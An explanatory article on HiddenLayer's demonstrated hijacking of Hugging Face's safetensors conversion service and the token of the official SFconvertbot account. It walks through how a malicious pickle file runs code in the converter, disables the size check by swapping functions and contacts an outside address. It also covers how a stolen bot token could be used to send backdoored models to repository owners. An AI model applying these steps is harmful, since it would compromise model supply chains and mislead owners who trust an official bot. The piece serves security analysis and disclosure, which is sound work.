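# The hijacking of Hugging Face's model conversion bot and the risk of bots trusted across many repositories

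## Model files, pull requests and bot accounts on a model hub

Hugging Face runs the largest public model hub, a website where people publish, version and download machine learning models. Many of those models come in an older file format that can run hidden code on the computer of anyone who opens them. The company therefore designed a safer format, safetensors, and a free service that converted old files to it. In February 2024, the security firm HiddenLayer showed in *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* that an attacker could take over the service by giving it a model file in the old format. The file's code ran on the machine that also held the login secret of SFconvertbot, the official Hugging Face account that offered the converted files to model owners. With that secret, an attacker could have offered altered models to owners across the site under a name that many of them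 trusted. HiddenLayer's researchers did not take the secret and stopped once they had confirmed the flaw.

The hub has since grown to more than 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million small web applications, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of software that reads the older format, reports 2.7 million models as of April 2026.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

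A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights. The copy of the language model GPT-2 on the hub has about 137 million of them. To share a model, a developer saves the weights to a file, which someone else's program then loads. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, saves weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. The loading program carries them out in order, as Hugging Face explains in *Pickle Scanning*. Most of the instructions do simple things, such as reading a number or putting items in a list. But some import a function or class by name from the Python software on the machine loading the file, and another calls it with arguments that the file supplies. Pickle has these instructions because Python programmers save many kinds of custom objects, and the loader often has to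 call a function or class to rebuild them.

Suppose someone makes a pickle file with instructions to call Python's print function with the word "hello". A person who opens the file expecting a model sees "hello" on the screen, and the loader has worked as designed. It would call a function that deletes documents or sends data over the internet in the same way. Pickle stores functions by name only, so an attacker cannot simply pack a new function into the file. That restriction protects very little, because the file can name built-in Python functions that run text as code.

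Python's developers warn near the top of the *pickle* documentation page, "Only unpickle data you trust." They contrast pickle with JSON, a plain-text format for simple values such as numbers, words and lists. Unlike unpickling, reading a stranger's JSON does not in itself let the stranger run code.

Most of the data in a PyTorch file is harmless. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2017) describes a zip archive in which one folder holds the raw numbers and a separate pickle file, data.pkl, describes how to assemble them into tensors (grids of numbers, each with a name and a shape). The danger is in the pickle file, which, unlike the raw numbers, can run code when loaded. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has limited what the pickle file can do by default, a setting called weights-only loading, but in February 2024 programs still had to turn it on.

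Hugging Face also scans uploaded pickle files. Its scanner reads the instructions in each file without carrying them out, lists the functions the file would import, and highlights suspicious ones. The company tells users that "this is not 100% foolproof". A converter is at greater risk than a scanner because it needs the tensors themselves, and the ordinary way to get them is to load the file, which carries out its instructions.

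### What safetensors changes, and what it leaves alone

Safetensors replaces the pickled description with one that contains no instructions. Hugging Face specifies the file as three parts in a row:

1. The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, N, which gives the length of the header.
2. The next N bytes hold the header, written in JSON. For each tensor it lists a name, a number type, a shape, and the positions where that tensor's data begin and end.
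3. The rest of the file holds the raw numbers.

Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows GPT-2's header. One entry describes a tensor of type F32, which uses 4 bytes per number. The tensor is a single row of 768 numbers, and its data run from position 223,154,176 to position 223,157,248. That is 3,072 bytes, or 768 times 4. To load the tensor, a program reads a length, parses some JSON and copies those bytes. It never looks up or calls a function named in the file.

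The security firm Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library in 2023. It found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, according to *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, a post by EleutherAI, one of the three organizations behind the audit. The post notes that nobody can prove the absence of flaws.

A safetensors file cannot hold a model's architecture, the code that determines how the tensors combine to produce an output. That code usually comes from a library such as transformers, Hugging Face's software for loading and running models, but some publishers supply their own Python code next to the weights. Hugging Face's *Loading models* advises extra care with these models, because a user who turns on the option to trust such code runs whatever the publisher wrote. Safetensors does not remove this risk, although it closes another route by which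 a downloaded model can run code.

More important for the SFconvertbot case, the format does not restrict the values of a model's numbers. Changing the 768 numbers in the GPT-2 entry above, while keeping their type, shape and position, leaves the header identical and the file valid. An attacker can therefore add a backdoor, which is a change to a model's numbers that makes it misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses. HiddenLayer gives the example of a model altered so that someone can get past a facial recognition system. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists as a finding that the library does not check for exceptional values, such as infinity or "not a number". A library that accepts those values will also accept ordinary numbers chosen to create a backdoor.

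Owners will not catch malicious changes by eye either. HiddenLayer points out that model files are not readable by humans, so viewing the old and new versions side by side is useless, and only a program can compare them. For a plain conversion, this check is conceptually simple because the numbers should match the originals, but an owner who trusts the sender has little reason to run it.

Pickle is still in use. *DITTO* (2026), a paper about a new scanner for pickle-based models, examined 10,023 recently created and popular repositories on Hugging Face and found pickle files in 929 (9.3 percent). *PickleFuzzer* cites a count in which monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. That count overstates how often people open pickle files. *PickleBall* (2025) attributes 1.70 billion monthly downloads to repositories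 that hold both pickle and safetensors files, since owners often keep the old file after a conversion. Many people who download from these repositories never open the pickle file, because transformers loads the safetensors file whenever there is one.

### Repositories, pull requests and merging

Each model, dataset and web application on the hub has a repository, a folder that holds its files and their version history. People who download a model get the main version unless they request another.

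Outsiders can suggest changes to a repository through pull requests. Hugging Face introduced them on May 25, 2022, and stated in *Introducing Pull Requests and Discussions* (2022) that any community member can open one on any type of repository. Owners can switch them off, as Hugging Face notes in *Pull requests and Discussions*.

A pull request on Hugging Face puts the proposed files straight into the target repository, under their own label, such as refs/pr/42. An outsider's proposed model is therefore stored in the owner's repository before the owner has looked at it. On GitHub, the best-known site for sharing program code, a contributor usually works in a separate copy of the repository instead. People who copy a Hugging Face repository do not receive the proposed files by default, but they can request them by label. The files become part of the main version only if somebody merges the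 pull request, that is, accepts the change.

The 2022 announcement is imprecise about who may merge a pull request, listing "open, comment, merge, or close" together as things that community members can do. The access rules are stricter. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes four roles within an organization's groups of repositories. Members with the read role can view files, contributors can change only the repositories they created, members with the write role can change every repository in the group, and admins can also manage the other members.

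To upload data for a change, a program needs write access to "the particular repository and ref", according to Hugging Face's *Xet documentation*, which covers the hub's storage system. A ref is a label such as refs/pr/42 or the one that marks the main version. Villanova del Moral (2024), a developer at Hugging Face, found while repairing one of the company's libraries that the hub returned a "forbidden" error when a user without write permission tried to create an ordinary branch, even if the branch already existed. A stranger can open a pull request, but someone with write permission has to merge it because merging changes the main version.

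The conversion service worked within these rules. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025), a user enters the address of a repository, and the service converts the PyTorch file and opens a pull request offering the owner a new file called model.safetensors. Anyone can request a conversion for any public repository, so an owner may receive a pull request from the official bot without having asked for it.

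Merging such a pull request adds one file and leaves the original in place, but it can change which weights users load. Transformers loads the safetensors file when a repository has both formats, and in 2023 it already did so for users who had the safetensors library installed. After the merge, those users load the weights in the new file instead of the ones the owner uploaded.

### Tokens, Spaces and service accounts

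A program can do all of this automatically. Hugging Face's *Interact with Discussions and Pull Requests* gives the commands for opening and merging pull requests from a script. To open one, the script needs an access token, a secret string used in place of a password. The hub treats whoever presents the token as the account it belongs to.

Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types of token. A read token lets its holder read whatever the account can read, including private repositories. A write token also lets its holder change any repository the account can change. The account's owner can limit a fine-grained token to particular resources, such as a single model. Hugging Face recommends using only fine-grained tokens for programs in regular use, because a leak then does less damage. If a broader token leaks, anyone who finds it can use the account's private repositories until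 the owner replaces the token.

Programs that use tokens often run in Spaces. A Space is a container, an isolated environment on Hugging Face's servers where a user or the company itself runs a web application. The conversion service ran in one. HiddenLayer judged that the container kept most of the risk away from Hugging Face's own systems and left it with the repositories and their users. The container does not protect a token inside it from a stranger's code running within the application. The application must be able to read the token to use it, so that code can normally read it too.

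A service account is an account that an automated program uses. SFconvertbot is one in this general sense, since a program uses it to open pull requests. Since June 12, 2026, Hugging Face has also sold a product called service accounts. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, the product lets large organizations create identities that belong to the organization rather than to any one employee, and these work only with fine-grained tokens. According to its *Tokens Management* page, they give automated access to an organization's own resources. SFconvertbot is years older than the product and instead worked on other people's repositories.

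### Three powers that people call "write access"

Judging how serious the case is requires distinguishing three powers that an attacker with the bot's token might have had. People often group all three under "write access" to the hub.

The ability to propose a change is the weakest of these permissions. HiddenLayer stresses in its summary that an attacker could have sent malicious pull requests to any repository on the site. That alone adds little, because any member, even one with a new account, can open a pull request wherever the owner has not turned them off.

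Changing the main version of a repository requires write permission on that repository, and a token can't grant permissions its account lacks. If SFconvertbot had no write role in a Google repository, for example, someone who stole its token could only propose a change there and wait for it to be accepted.

The remaining power is that people trust a proposal because of the name on it. Administrators don't grant this power, and it doesn't appear on any settings page. SFconvertbot had it because the account was official and its pull requests offered a security improvement. HiddenLayer wrote that owners widely accepted these changes without dispute, but Casey and colleagues collected the service's pull requests and found that a majority of developers ignored them. The systematic count deserves more weight than HiddenLayer's impression, but the risk remains because an attacker can send the same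 proposal to thousands of owners and needs only some of them to accept. Owners who merge it use their own permission to change the main version on the attacker's behalf.

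## 2022 to 2023: the conversion service and the audit that warned about it

SFconvertbot did not exist when Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. At first, the company's employees proposed converted models under their own names. In *Convert weights to .safetensors*, julien-c offered a new file for GPT-2 and merged it without waiting for a review. On February 19, 2023, another employee, Narsil (2023), proposed a converted file for a larger version of GPT-2 in *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*, and a colleague accepted it three days later. Narsil is the username of Nicolas Patry, who was also a contact for Trail of Bits' security audit that spring.

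The same two employees built the conversion service. According to the Space's history on Hugging Face, julien-c imported the first files and Narsil then reworked the code. The first import was around autumn 2022, based on the file dates.

### From the requester's account to a shared bot

Users entered a repository name and an access token in the early web form. The program used that token to open the pull request, so the pull request appeared under the user's account. A read token was enough.

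Hugging Face used the same design in a related Space. After converting a public model, that Space adds the model's name, the pull request's URL and the time to a public dataset. Casey and colleagues later took 8,333 pull requests from that dataset.

The program needed its own token to write to the dataset. It read this token from an environment variable, a named value that a program receives from the system it runs on. So even in the design without a bot, the program that opened strangers' pickle files had access to a Hugging Face token. The sister Space's code uses the token only for the log, and does not show what else the token could have been used for.

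The requester's token was also at risk. To have a stranger's model converted, a requester gave a token to a program that then opened the stranger's file. Code in that file could have stolen the token and used it to read the requester's private repositories.

Casey and colleagues date the move to SFconvertbot to March 2023. The bot was certainly active by April 3, when an owner merged two of its conversions listed in Hugging Face's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model* (2023). But the web form's code changed later. A version from about mid-2023, according to Hugging Face's file dates, still used the requester's token to open every pull request. That version no longer wrote to the public dataset, which a comment in the code attributes to a bug in large-file storage.

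The next version of Hugging Face's form uses the service's own token for public models and requires users to supply a token only for private ones. A comment in the form explains one switch of tokens with the words "so we make the PR on behalf of the bot". The change dates from about November 2023, eight months after the date Casey and colleagues give.

Both dates can be right if Hugging Face first used the bot for conversions that Hugging Face itself started. *Does not update outdated models*, a 2023 complaint by a model owner who signs as Ed, supports this reading. Ed wrote that the bot had stopped sending pull requests after a change to the original model. Ed had assumed that the bot would keep the safetensors file up to date, and expected that most owners would never look at the Space. After Ed deleted the old safetensors file, a new pull request arrived, which is hard to explain if conversions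 began only when somebody filled in the form.

Hugging Face gave no reason for the switch in the change itself, which is titled "Moving to gradio 4.4.1" after an upgrade of Gradio, the library that draws the web form. A likely reason appears in a change that Hugging Face employees made to the transformers library. When a model had no safetensors weights, the library would now look for an open pull request that contained them. If there wasn't one, it called the Space to convert the model, waited, and loaded the result. The description of the change, reproduced by the code review tool SemanticDiff, also includes the item "Remove the token". A service that runs automatically for anyone who loads a public model works more smoothly if it doesn't need a credential from each user, and a bot account makes that possible.

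The new design was better for people who converted public models, because they no longer had to paste a token into a form. But it was worse if an attacker got inside the program, because an official account's token was always there. Under the old design, the attacker could have taken the tokens of people who happened to use the program, and a pull request opened with one of those tokens would have carried an ordinary user's name.

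### How a conversion worked

The steps below follow Hugging Face's conversion script as it stood on March 10, 2023, ten days before the audit began. Narsil (2023) made a small correction to the script that day in *Update convert.py*. The first step took place in the web form, which passed the request to the script.

1. A user enters the name of a repository, such as gpt2. The web application prepares a connection to the hub with a token and hands it to the script.
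2. The script lists the repository's files. It stops if it finds a safetensors file, or an open pull request with the script's standard title.
3. It downloads the PyTorch file, usually called pytorch_model.bin, and loads it with torch.load, PyTorch's ordinary loading function. The script sets no restriction on what the pickle inside may do, so any code in the file runs at this point.
4. It tidies the tensors. Two names in a model can refer to the same block of numbers, for example when a language model uses one table both to read words and to produce them. The script keeps one name, drops the others, and saves the result as model.safetensors.
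5. It compares the sizes of the two files and stops if the new one is more than 1 percent larger. If the original has 500 megabytes, the new file may have up to 505. There is no lower limit.
6. It reads the new file back and checks that every tensor is exactly equal to the one in memory.
7. If the model belongs to the transformers library, the script builds it from the old weights and again from the new ones, gives both versions the same dummy input, and compares the outputs. For a language model the input is the numbers 0 to 9, standing for ten pieces of text. For an image model it is a random picture of 224 by 224 pixels.
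8. It uploads the new file and opens a pull request.

For a large model split across several files, the script repeats steps 3 to 6 for each file and writes a new index. For models from other libraries, it converts every file ending in .bin or .ckpt and skips step 7.

Anyone could request a conversion of any public repository, so an attacker could upload a malicious model to a new account and submit it within minutes. The service would open the file to convert it, so the attacker did not need to trick anyone into opening it.

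The service also kept no record of which original a converted file came from. Ed suggested that the safetensors file store a hash of the original model (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the model file does), but the script did not do this in March 2023. An owner who received a pull request could not tell from the converted file whether it matched the current weights, an older version or something else.

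### Converted files in use before anyone merged them

Hugging Face wanted people to benefit from a conversion even if the model's owner never responded. *What is safetensors ?*, an early 2023 page in the documentation of its image-generation library diffusers, sent users to the Space whenever a model lacked safetensors weights. It then showed them how to load the new file from the pull request by giving its label, such as refs/pr/22, "even before the branch gets accepted by the original author".

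By about mid-2023, Hugging Face was attaching a standard description to the bot's pull requests. The full text, which is in Hugging Face's later copy, states that the new file is equivalent to the old one but cannot contain arbitrary code, and that owners may ignore the pull request. It adds that the widgets on the model's page, where visitors can try the model, will use the new file even if nobody merges the pull request.

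Together with the automatic loading in transformers, this gave a converted file three ways to reach users without the owner's consent. The owner still decided what went into the main version, but the service's output affected these users immediately, and its correctness depended on the script's own checks.

### Why the checks could not stop a malicious file

The checks in steps 5 to 7 are sensible protection against accidental errors. If the script failed to detect that two names shared one block of numbers, it might write the block twice, and the size check would catch the increase. If it dropped a tensor that the model needed, the comparison of outputs would probably catch the error.

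None of these checks protects against a file that runs code, because they all come after step 3 and run in the same process (the same running copy of the program) as the file's code. Python lets code in a process replace functions that other code in that process will call later. The file's code can therefore replace the size check with a function that does nothing, make the function that saves the tensors write different numbers, or make the comparison count two different tensors as equal. If the script then reports success, that shows only that it reached its last line. HiddenLayer's researchers later disabled the size check in this way.

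The equality check has another weakness, even if nobody tampers with it. It compares the new file with the tensors in memory, which are whatever the pickle file produced when loaded. If the pickle's instructions produced altered tensors, the script would copy them, compare the copy with those same altered tensors, and find a match.

An attack could affect more than one model. The web application stayed open for further requests, which it handled one at a time from a short queue. If a malicious file replaced a function, the replacement could still be in place when the next person's harmless model arrived. The pull request for that model would then contain the attacker's weights.

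A reliable check has to run where the file's code cannot reach it and read the original weights without running the pickle's instructions. Adding more checks to the same script would not have helped.

Using a second program to open the pull request would also have helped, because the program that opened the untrusted file could then have worked on public models without a token. The script needed the hub connection in step 2, to list the repository's files, and again in step 8. It opened the untrusted file between those steps, while the connection and the token inside it were still in memory.

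### Moving the risk to Hugging Face's servers

Hugging Face knew that people might submit malicious files. Its diffusers documentation told users that if a file contained anything bad, it would be a problem for the hub rather than for their own computers, and added, "And we're equipped with dealing with it." Hugging Face's *Convert weights to safetensors* also recommends the Space as the easiest way to convert a model already on the hub.

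This was reasonable advice for the person asking, because opening a suspicious pickle file on somebody else's machine is safer than opening it on your own. The claim about being equipped was also partly right, if it referred to the container that separated the service from the company's own systems. But the advice covered only the risks to the user's computer and the hub's servers. It left out the risk to the owners of other repositories, who would receive proposals from whoever controlled the service.

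### The auditors' finding

Trail of Bits specifically warned Hugging Face about this less than a year before HiddenLayer published its attack. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the AI company Stability AI had commissioned the firm to audit the safetensors library. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes a review by two consultants from March 20 to 24, 2023. The firm delivered the final report on May 3, with ten findings: three of medium severity, three low, three informational and one undetermined.

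The undetermined finding, TOB-SFTN-8, is titled "PyTorch conversion utility is vulnerable to arbitrary code execution". The consultants pointed out that the conversion script, which was part of the library's code, called torch.load without turning on weights-only loading. In their example attack, someone uploads a malicious PyTorch model to the hub, and when the script converts it, the attacker's code runs on the hub. They rated the difficulty as low, the grade Trail of Bits uses for well-known flaws that an attacker can exploit with public tools or a simple script.

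Dahlgren and colleagues did not grade the severity because they did not know whether Hugging Face was running the script on the hub or, if so, how it was protected. Both questions concerned the Space, which was outside the code they had been hired to review. The answer to the first was public: the diffusers documentation already described a Space that downloaded pickle files and converted them, and HiddenLayer found that this Space took its code directly from the safetensors project. Patry, a contact for the audit, had worked on both the Space and safetensors. The published report does not record whether anyone discussed the matter.

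The finding might not have received the highest grade even if the auditors had known how the script was used. Trail of Bits reserves that grade for flaws that could affect many users and have serious reputational, legal or financial consequences. A hijacked official bot would plausibly qualify, but in March 2023 the bot was only just starting, and the web form probably still worked with the requesters' tokens. An accurate grade at that time would have depended on what Hugging Face's own token could do and on how the automatic conversions ran. The auditors could have established with one question that the script was in use and that strangers could choose its input.

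The finding also received little attention compared with the others. The report's summary highlights a different problem, that a safetensors file could carry extra data at the end. This made it possible to build one file that two programs would read as two different models. The consultants demonstrated the technique by making their PDF report also work as a ZIP archive.

When EleutherAI announced the results, it listed four important findings but left out the conversion script. It said the auditors had found "no critical security flaw leading to arbitrary code execution", which is fair for the format and the library that reads it, but readers could easily think it also covered the conversion tool. The one finding about arbitrary code execution had no severity grade, so it could not count as critical. To their credit, the three organizations published the full report, which includes the warning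 on page 33.

### A confirmation prompt as the repair

The auditors recommended that, in the short term, Hugging Face add documentation warning people not to run the script on untrusted files. In the long term, they recommended that it turn on weights-only loading if possible, or else remove the script.

On April 26, 2023, Trail of Bits reviewed the fixes and marked nine of the ten findings as resolved, including number 8. Hugging Face had added a warning and a confirmation message to the script in pull request 219 of the safetensors project. This went slightly further than the short-term advice, because users had to respond to the message. It did not carry out the long-term advice, and torch.load still ran without restriction when HiddenLayer examined the service in early 2024. Trail of Bits says its fix reviews cover specific parts of the code and are not a comprehensive analysis of the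 system. "Resolved" therefore applied to the script as the auditors had seen it, run by hand on a user's own computer.

The prompt had no effect on the hosted service. In the copy of the script that Hugging Face had online in March 2026, the prompt is in the last part of the file, which runs only when someone starts the script from a command line. The web application instead imports the conversion function and calls it directly, which skips the prompt. HiddenLayer noticed the same difference in early 2024.

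Showing the question on the web form would not have helped either. A confirmation prompt works when the person answering it is the one a malicious file would harm, as on the command line. On a public web service, the person answering may be the attacker, who has reason to click yes.

The wording in the 2026 copy is also a problem, although Hugging Face may have revised it since 2023. The warning calls unpickling "inherently unsafe" and continues, "If you do not trust this file, we invite you to use" the conversion Space, Google Colab (a Google service that runs Python code on remote machines) or another hosted solution. Pressing Enter without typing anything counts as agreement, and the -y option skips the question.

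Google Colab is a sound suggestion because a user can open the file in a temporary session that holds no secrets, then discard the session. The conversion Space was a much worse place for a suspicious file while it loaded pickles without restriction, because it held a Hugging Face credential. Anyone who followed the advice to use the Space during that time protected their own computer but put that credential at risk.

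In about November 2023, before it adopted weights-only loading in the script, Hugging Face switched the web form to the bot's token. By then the finding had counted as resolved for about seven months, but the flaw it described now exposed an official account's token to any file a stranger submitted.

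## February 2024: the demonstrated hijacking of the conversion service

HiddenLayer published its attack on February 21, 2024. The two researchers behind it, Eoin Wickens and Kasimir Schulz, had wondered how the conversion service loaded PyTorch files from strangers. They read the script and found the unrestricted torch.load call that Trail of Bits had flagged a year earlier. They then asked whether someone could take over the service by giving it a PyTorch file to convert.

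HiddenLayer gave no dates for its tests, but they probably took place in the three months before publication, because the web form it describes used the bot's token, which the form had done only since about November 2023. A file listing from March 2026 on Hugging Face shows no later change to the web application, so today's public code is the code the researchers attacked.

### A model that printed "hi"

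The researchers built their test model from AlexNet, an image recognition network that anyone can download through torchvision, PyTorch's library for image models. They added an instruction to its pickle file that made Python print "hi". They first gave the model to a copy of the service that they ran themselves, rather than to the live one.

The word "hi" appeared in the output, which confirmed that the converter ran code from the file. But the script's size check then stopped the conversion, so no pull request followed.

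HiddenLayer's explanation is that the added code changed the model's size by more than 1 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the script. AlexNet's roughly 61 million weights take up about 240 megabytes, so a 1 percent change would be more than 2 megabytes, and an instruction to print one word takes only a few dozen bytes. Extra code also makes the original file larger, but the size check in the mid-2023 script on Hugging Face rejects the conversion only if the converted file is the larger of the two. Perhaps the researchers' method of inserting the code also compressed the original file, which would make the converted one look too big in comparison. The cause doesn't affect the rest of the attack, because the researchers then disabled the check.

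### Disabling the size check

The researchers first considered using a much larger model, in which the added code would make up a smaller share of the file. But they wanted an attack that worked with any PyTorch model, so they looked for a way around the check itself. They could not change the file sizes, because the safetensors file does not exist yet when the malicious code runs.

The file's code ran before the script reached the size check, so it could also replace the check with a different function.

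The replacement had to accept two pieces of text, because the script passes two file names to the size check, and it had to finish without an error. The researchers chose an ordinary Python function that joins two parts of a file path. When the script called the size check, this function joined the two file names instead, and the script ignored the result and continued.

The first attempt at the swap failed because PyTorch would not accept an equals sign in the text of the instruction. Python programmers normally use that sign to give a name a new meaning, so the researchers used a built-in Python function that does the same job. With the swap in place, their copy of the service converted the malicious model.

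### The tests on Hugging Face's servers

The researchers then submitted the model to the real service. The service converted the file, and SFconvertbot opened a pull request in the researchers' own repository.

This is good but indirect evidence that the swap had also worked on Hugging Face's machine. The size check had blocked the earlier version of the model on the researchers' copy of the service, but HiddenLayer does not report submitting that version to the live service for comparison. A second live test, described below, gave more direct evidence.

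The pull request was apparently harmless. HiddenLayer describes it as a conversion of the test model and reports no change to the weights. The researchers showed that the official bot would open a pull request after loading a malicious file, but they did not use it to offer a malicious model to anyone else.

The researchers next looked for the bot's token, which they expected to find in the container that ran the file's code. The source code showed that the program read the token from an environment variable, which the file's code could also read. The web application's code, published as Hugging Face's *Convert any model to Safetensors and open a PR*, confirms this. The service must also have had a working token for SFconvertbot, because it opened the pull request in the researchers' repository from that account.

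A thief would also need a way to send the token out of the container. The container had to reach Hugging Face's own sites to download models and open pull requests, but Hugging Face might have blocked it from contacting anything else. To test this, the researchers set up a webhook, a web address that records the requests it receives, outside Hugging Face's domain. The webhook received a request that their malicious model sent from the live service.

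An attacker could have sent the token in a web request, but HiddenLayer stopped before that step. The step would have required only reading one variable and adding its value to a request, which are both routine in Python. Taking the token would have added little to the evidence, and it would have meant stealing a working credential for an official account.

Blocking outside addresses would have made the token harder to steal, but the token would still not have been safe. The script opened pull requests from inside the container, where the attacker's code was also running.

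### Testing in a replica whether a change lasts

The swapped size check only had to last until one conversion ended. The researchers also wanted to know whether a change could last long enough to affect the next person's model, which security researchers call persistence. If the service started a new process for every model, a malicious file could tamper only with its own conversion.

They tested this on a Space they built with Gradio, the library behind the real web form, and did not report testing it on the live service. Their small application ran any Python code a visitor typed in, which imitated loading a malicious pickle file. It also had a function that always returned "Hello World!", which stood in for the part of the real script that saves the converted file.

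The researchers entered code that replaced the greeting function with one that responded "pwned", hacker slang for "taken over". When they refreshed the page and entered their original harmless text, the application still responded "pwned". The refresh had connected them to the same running process, which contained their change.

HiddenLayer wrote that it "had now proved" that an attacker could run code whenever someone converted a model. Its experiment, which used a greeting in a replica, is too limited to prove this. It shows that a Gradio Space can keep running between visits and that a replaced function then stays replaced. Whether the same was true of the real conversion service depends on how that service ran.

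Hugging Face's code suggests that the conversion service ran the same way. The web application imports the conversion function once, when it starts, and calls it within the same process for each request. The documentation also warns that large models may take longer because the Space is busy converting other models, which is consistent with a single shared machine.

Unlike the real service's script, the replica did not compare the saved file with the tensors in memory. If an attacker replaced only the saving function in the real service, that comparison would fail and the script would stop. The attacker would also have to change the tensors in memory or disable the comparison. This would probably be easy, because the researchers had already disabled another check in the live service, but they did not show the whole sequence working, even in the replica.

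The live test may have accidentally left a lasting change. The researchers had replaced the size check with the path-joining function, and HiddenLayer does not mention restoring it. If the process kept running after the test, the service would have converted other people's models without the check until the next restart. The harm would have been small, since the check catches only accidental errors. The researchers could have tested whether changes lasted on the real service by submitting a model that the check should have rejected, but they report no such test.

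### What HiddenLayer tested and what it inferred

Wickens and Schulz describe their experiments alongside what an attacker could do next. The table separates the two.

| Claim | Evidence | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a model file runs during conversion | Tested | Local copy and live service |
| That code can disable a later check | Tested | Local copy and live service |
| The bot opens a pull request for the malicious model | Tested in the researchers' own repository | Live service |
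| The code can contact an outside address | Tested | Live service |
| The code can read the bot's token | Inferred from the source code | Not carried out |
| A change outlasts one request | Tested with a greeting function | Replica Space |
| An attacker can steal the bot's token | Inferred from the source code and the outside request | Not carried out |
| An attacker can send malicious pull requests to strangers as the bot | Inferred from the theft of the token | Not carried out |
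| An attacker can alter models that other people submit | Inferred from the replica | Not carried out |
| An attacker can steal the tokens of people converting private models | Inferred from the replica | Not carried out |

The inference that an attacker could steal the bot's token is better supported than the inference that an attacker could alter other people's models and steal their tokens. Stealing the bot's token required only two routine operations beyond what the researchers had done on the live service. The other attacks also required a change to persist on that service.

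### Impersonating the bot

With the stolen token, an attacker could open pull requests as SFconvertbot without using the conversion service again. The attacker could offer a backdoored version of the owner's model, a version that performed worse, or a different model.

A repository that had already been converted would still be vulnerable. The real script does not convert a model that already has a safetensors file, but HiddenLayer points out that an attacker with the token could simply send a new pull request.

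Pull requests on public repositories are visible, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. If thousands of owners received unrequested pull requests, one of them might compare the files and report the problem. Hugging Face could then revoke the token and review the bot's recent pull requests.

### Altering the models that other people submit

In the other attack, the attacker makes a lasting change to the conversion program so that it writes the attacker's weights into the models other people submit. This attack does not involve stealing the token.

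This is harder to notice because the real service opens the pull request, under its usual title, when the person who requested the conversion expects it. The attacker can also request the conversion of a valuable public model instead of waiting for someone else to do so.

The script would skip many popular models because they already had a safetensors file or an open conversion request. HiddenLayer describes an owner who uploads a new version of the PyTorch file and uses the compromised service to convert it. Under the script's rules, the owner would first have to delete the old safetensors file. An attacker whose code was already running in the process could probably disable that rule the same way as the size check.

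HiddenLayer did not build a backdoored model for this demonstration. Damaging a model's weights is easy, but a useful backdoor has to leave the model working normally for everyone else, which usually requires work specific to that model. An attacker could therefore have damaged every model that passed through the service, but would more plausibly have prepared backdoors for a few targets.

To stop both attacks, Hugging Face would have had to cancel the stolen token, which ends the impersonation, and restart the altered program, which removes the attacker's changes. Neither measure would have helped for long while the service still loaded pickle files without restriction, because the attacker could have submitted another one.

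An altered service could also have collected the tokens that users entered to convert private models. HiddenLayer wrote that an attacker could use such a token to compromise the user's repository and view every private model and dataset the user had access to. Hugging Face's form asked only for a read token, which would have let an attacker view private models but not overwrite them. Only users who had entered a token with write access risked having their models overwritten.

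### How the claims changed in retelling

Some of the confusion started with HiddenLayer itself. In the blog post, the researchers wrote that they "could in effect steal" the token of someone converting a private model. On the same day, HiddenLayer's press release *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024) stated that any user who had entered a token "is liable to have had their token stolen". This wording suggested that every such user's token might already have been stolen, although the researchers had found no theft. The company also said that the exposure affected everyone on the platform whose models had been converted.

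HiddenLayer's Janus, Bonner and Wickens were more careful in *Malice in Chains*, their slides for a 2024 security conference, where they described persistence as "possible by overwriting the bot code in memory". They also said that the safetensors format itself does not run code and that the weak point was the conversion service.

Two news reports made the demonstration sound weaker than it was. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024) said hijacking the hosted service was "hypothetically possible", although the researchers' code had already run there. Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* described the researchers' test on a local copy but omitted their later test on the live service. Readers of either report could reasonably have concluded that the attack had never worked on Hugging Face's servers.

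TechRadar exaggerated the threat in *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue*, which cites The Hacker News. TechRadar wrote that attackers could "make changes to any Hugging Face repository", but The Hacker News had written that they could request changes, which owners would still have had to merge.

*Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an item in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, confused the conversion service with the safetensors file format. It reported that HiddenLayer had found a way to "compromise Safetensors" and listed safetensors among the essential modules with vulnerabilities. This might have led readers to avoid safetensors files and stay with pickle, which is more dangerous. The item also said the attack affected only models that give the bot "security clearance", but the bot could open a pull request without the owner's permission.

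TechHQ's *Hugging Face Safetensors vulnerable to supply chain attacks* added that "investigations are continuing". HiddenLayer had already written that it stopped once it confirmed its findings, and no other investigation is publicly known.

### Disclosure and Hugging Face's silence

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing to give the company time to shut down the service or add safeguards. HiddenLayer did not say when it made contact or whether anyone replied. If the tests took place after the form changed in about November 2023, Hugging Face had at most around three months' notice.

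The researchers said they felt obliged to publish so that people could find any compromised models before those models did damage. This is a sensible reason, since only a repository's owners can decide what to do about a file they have merged. Publication also carried a risk, because the post showed how to disable the size check and where to find the token. HiddenLayer did not make clear whether Hugging Face had fixed the vulnerability by the time of publication.

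Hugging Face does not appear to have responded publicly to the research. The Hacker News, Security Boulevard and TechRadar covered it without quoting a reply from the company. Hugging Face later restricted what pickle files could do in the conversion script, but that change does not show whether the company had looked for earlier break-ins.

### Had someone already compromised the service?

HiddenLayer raised this possibility, and it was worth taking seriously because anyone who read the Trail of Bits report could have known of the weakness since the spring of 2023.

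Security Boulevard reports that the security firm JFrog had also found about 100 malicious models on the hub, around 95 percent of them built with PyTorch. One contained code that connected to an outside computer and would have let someone there control the machine that loaded the model. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that other security researchers may have created some of these files.

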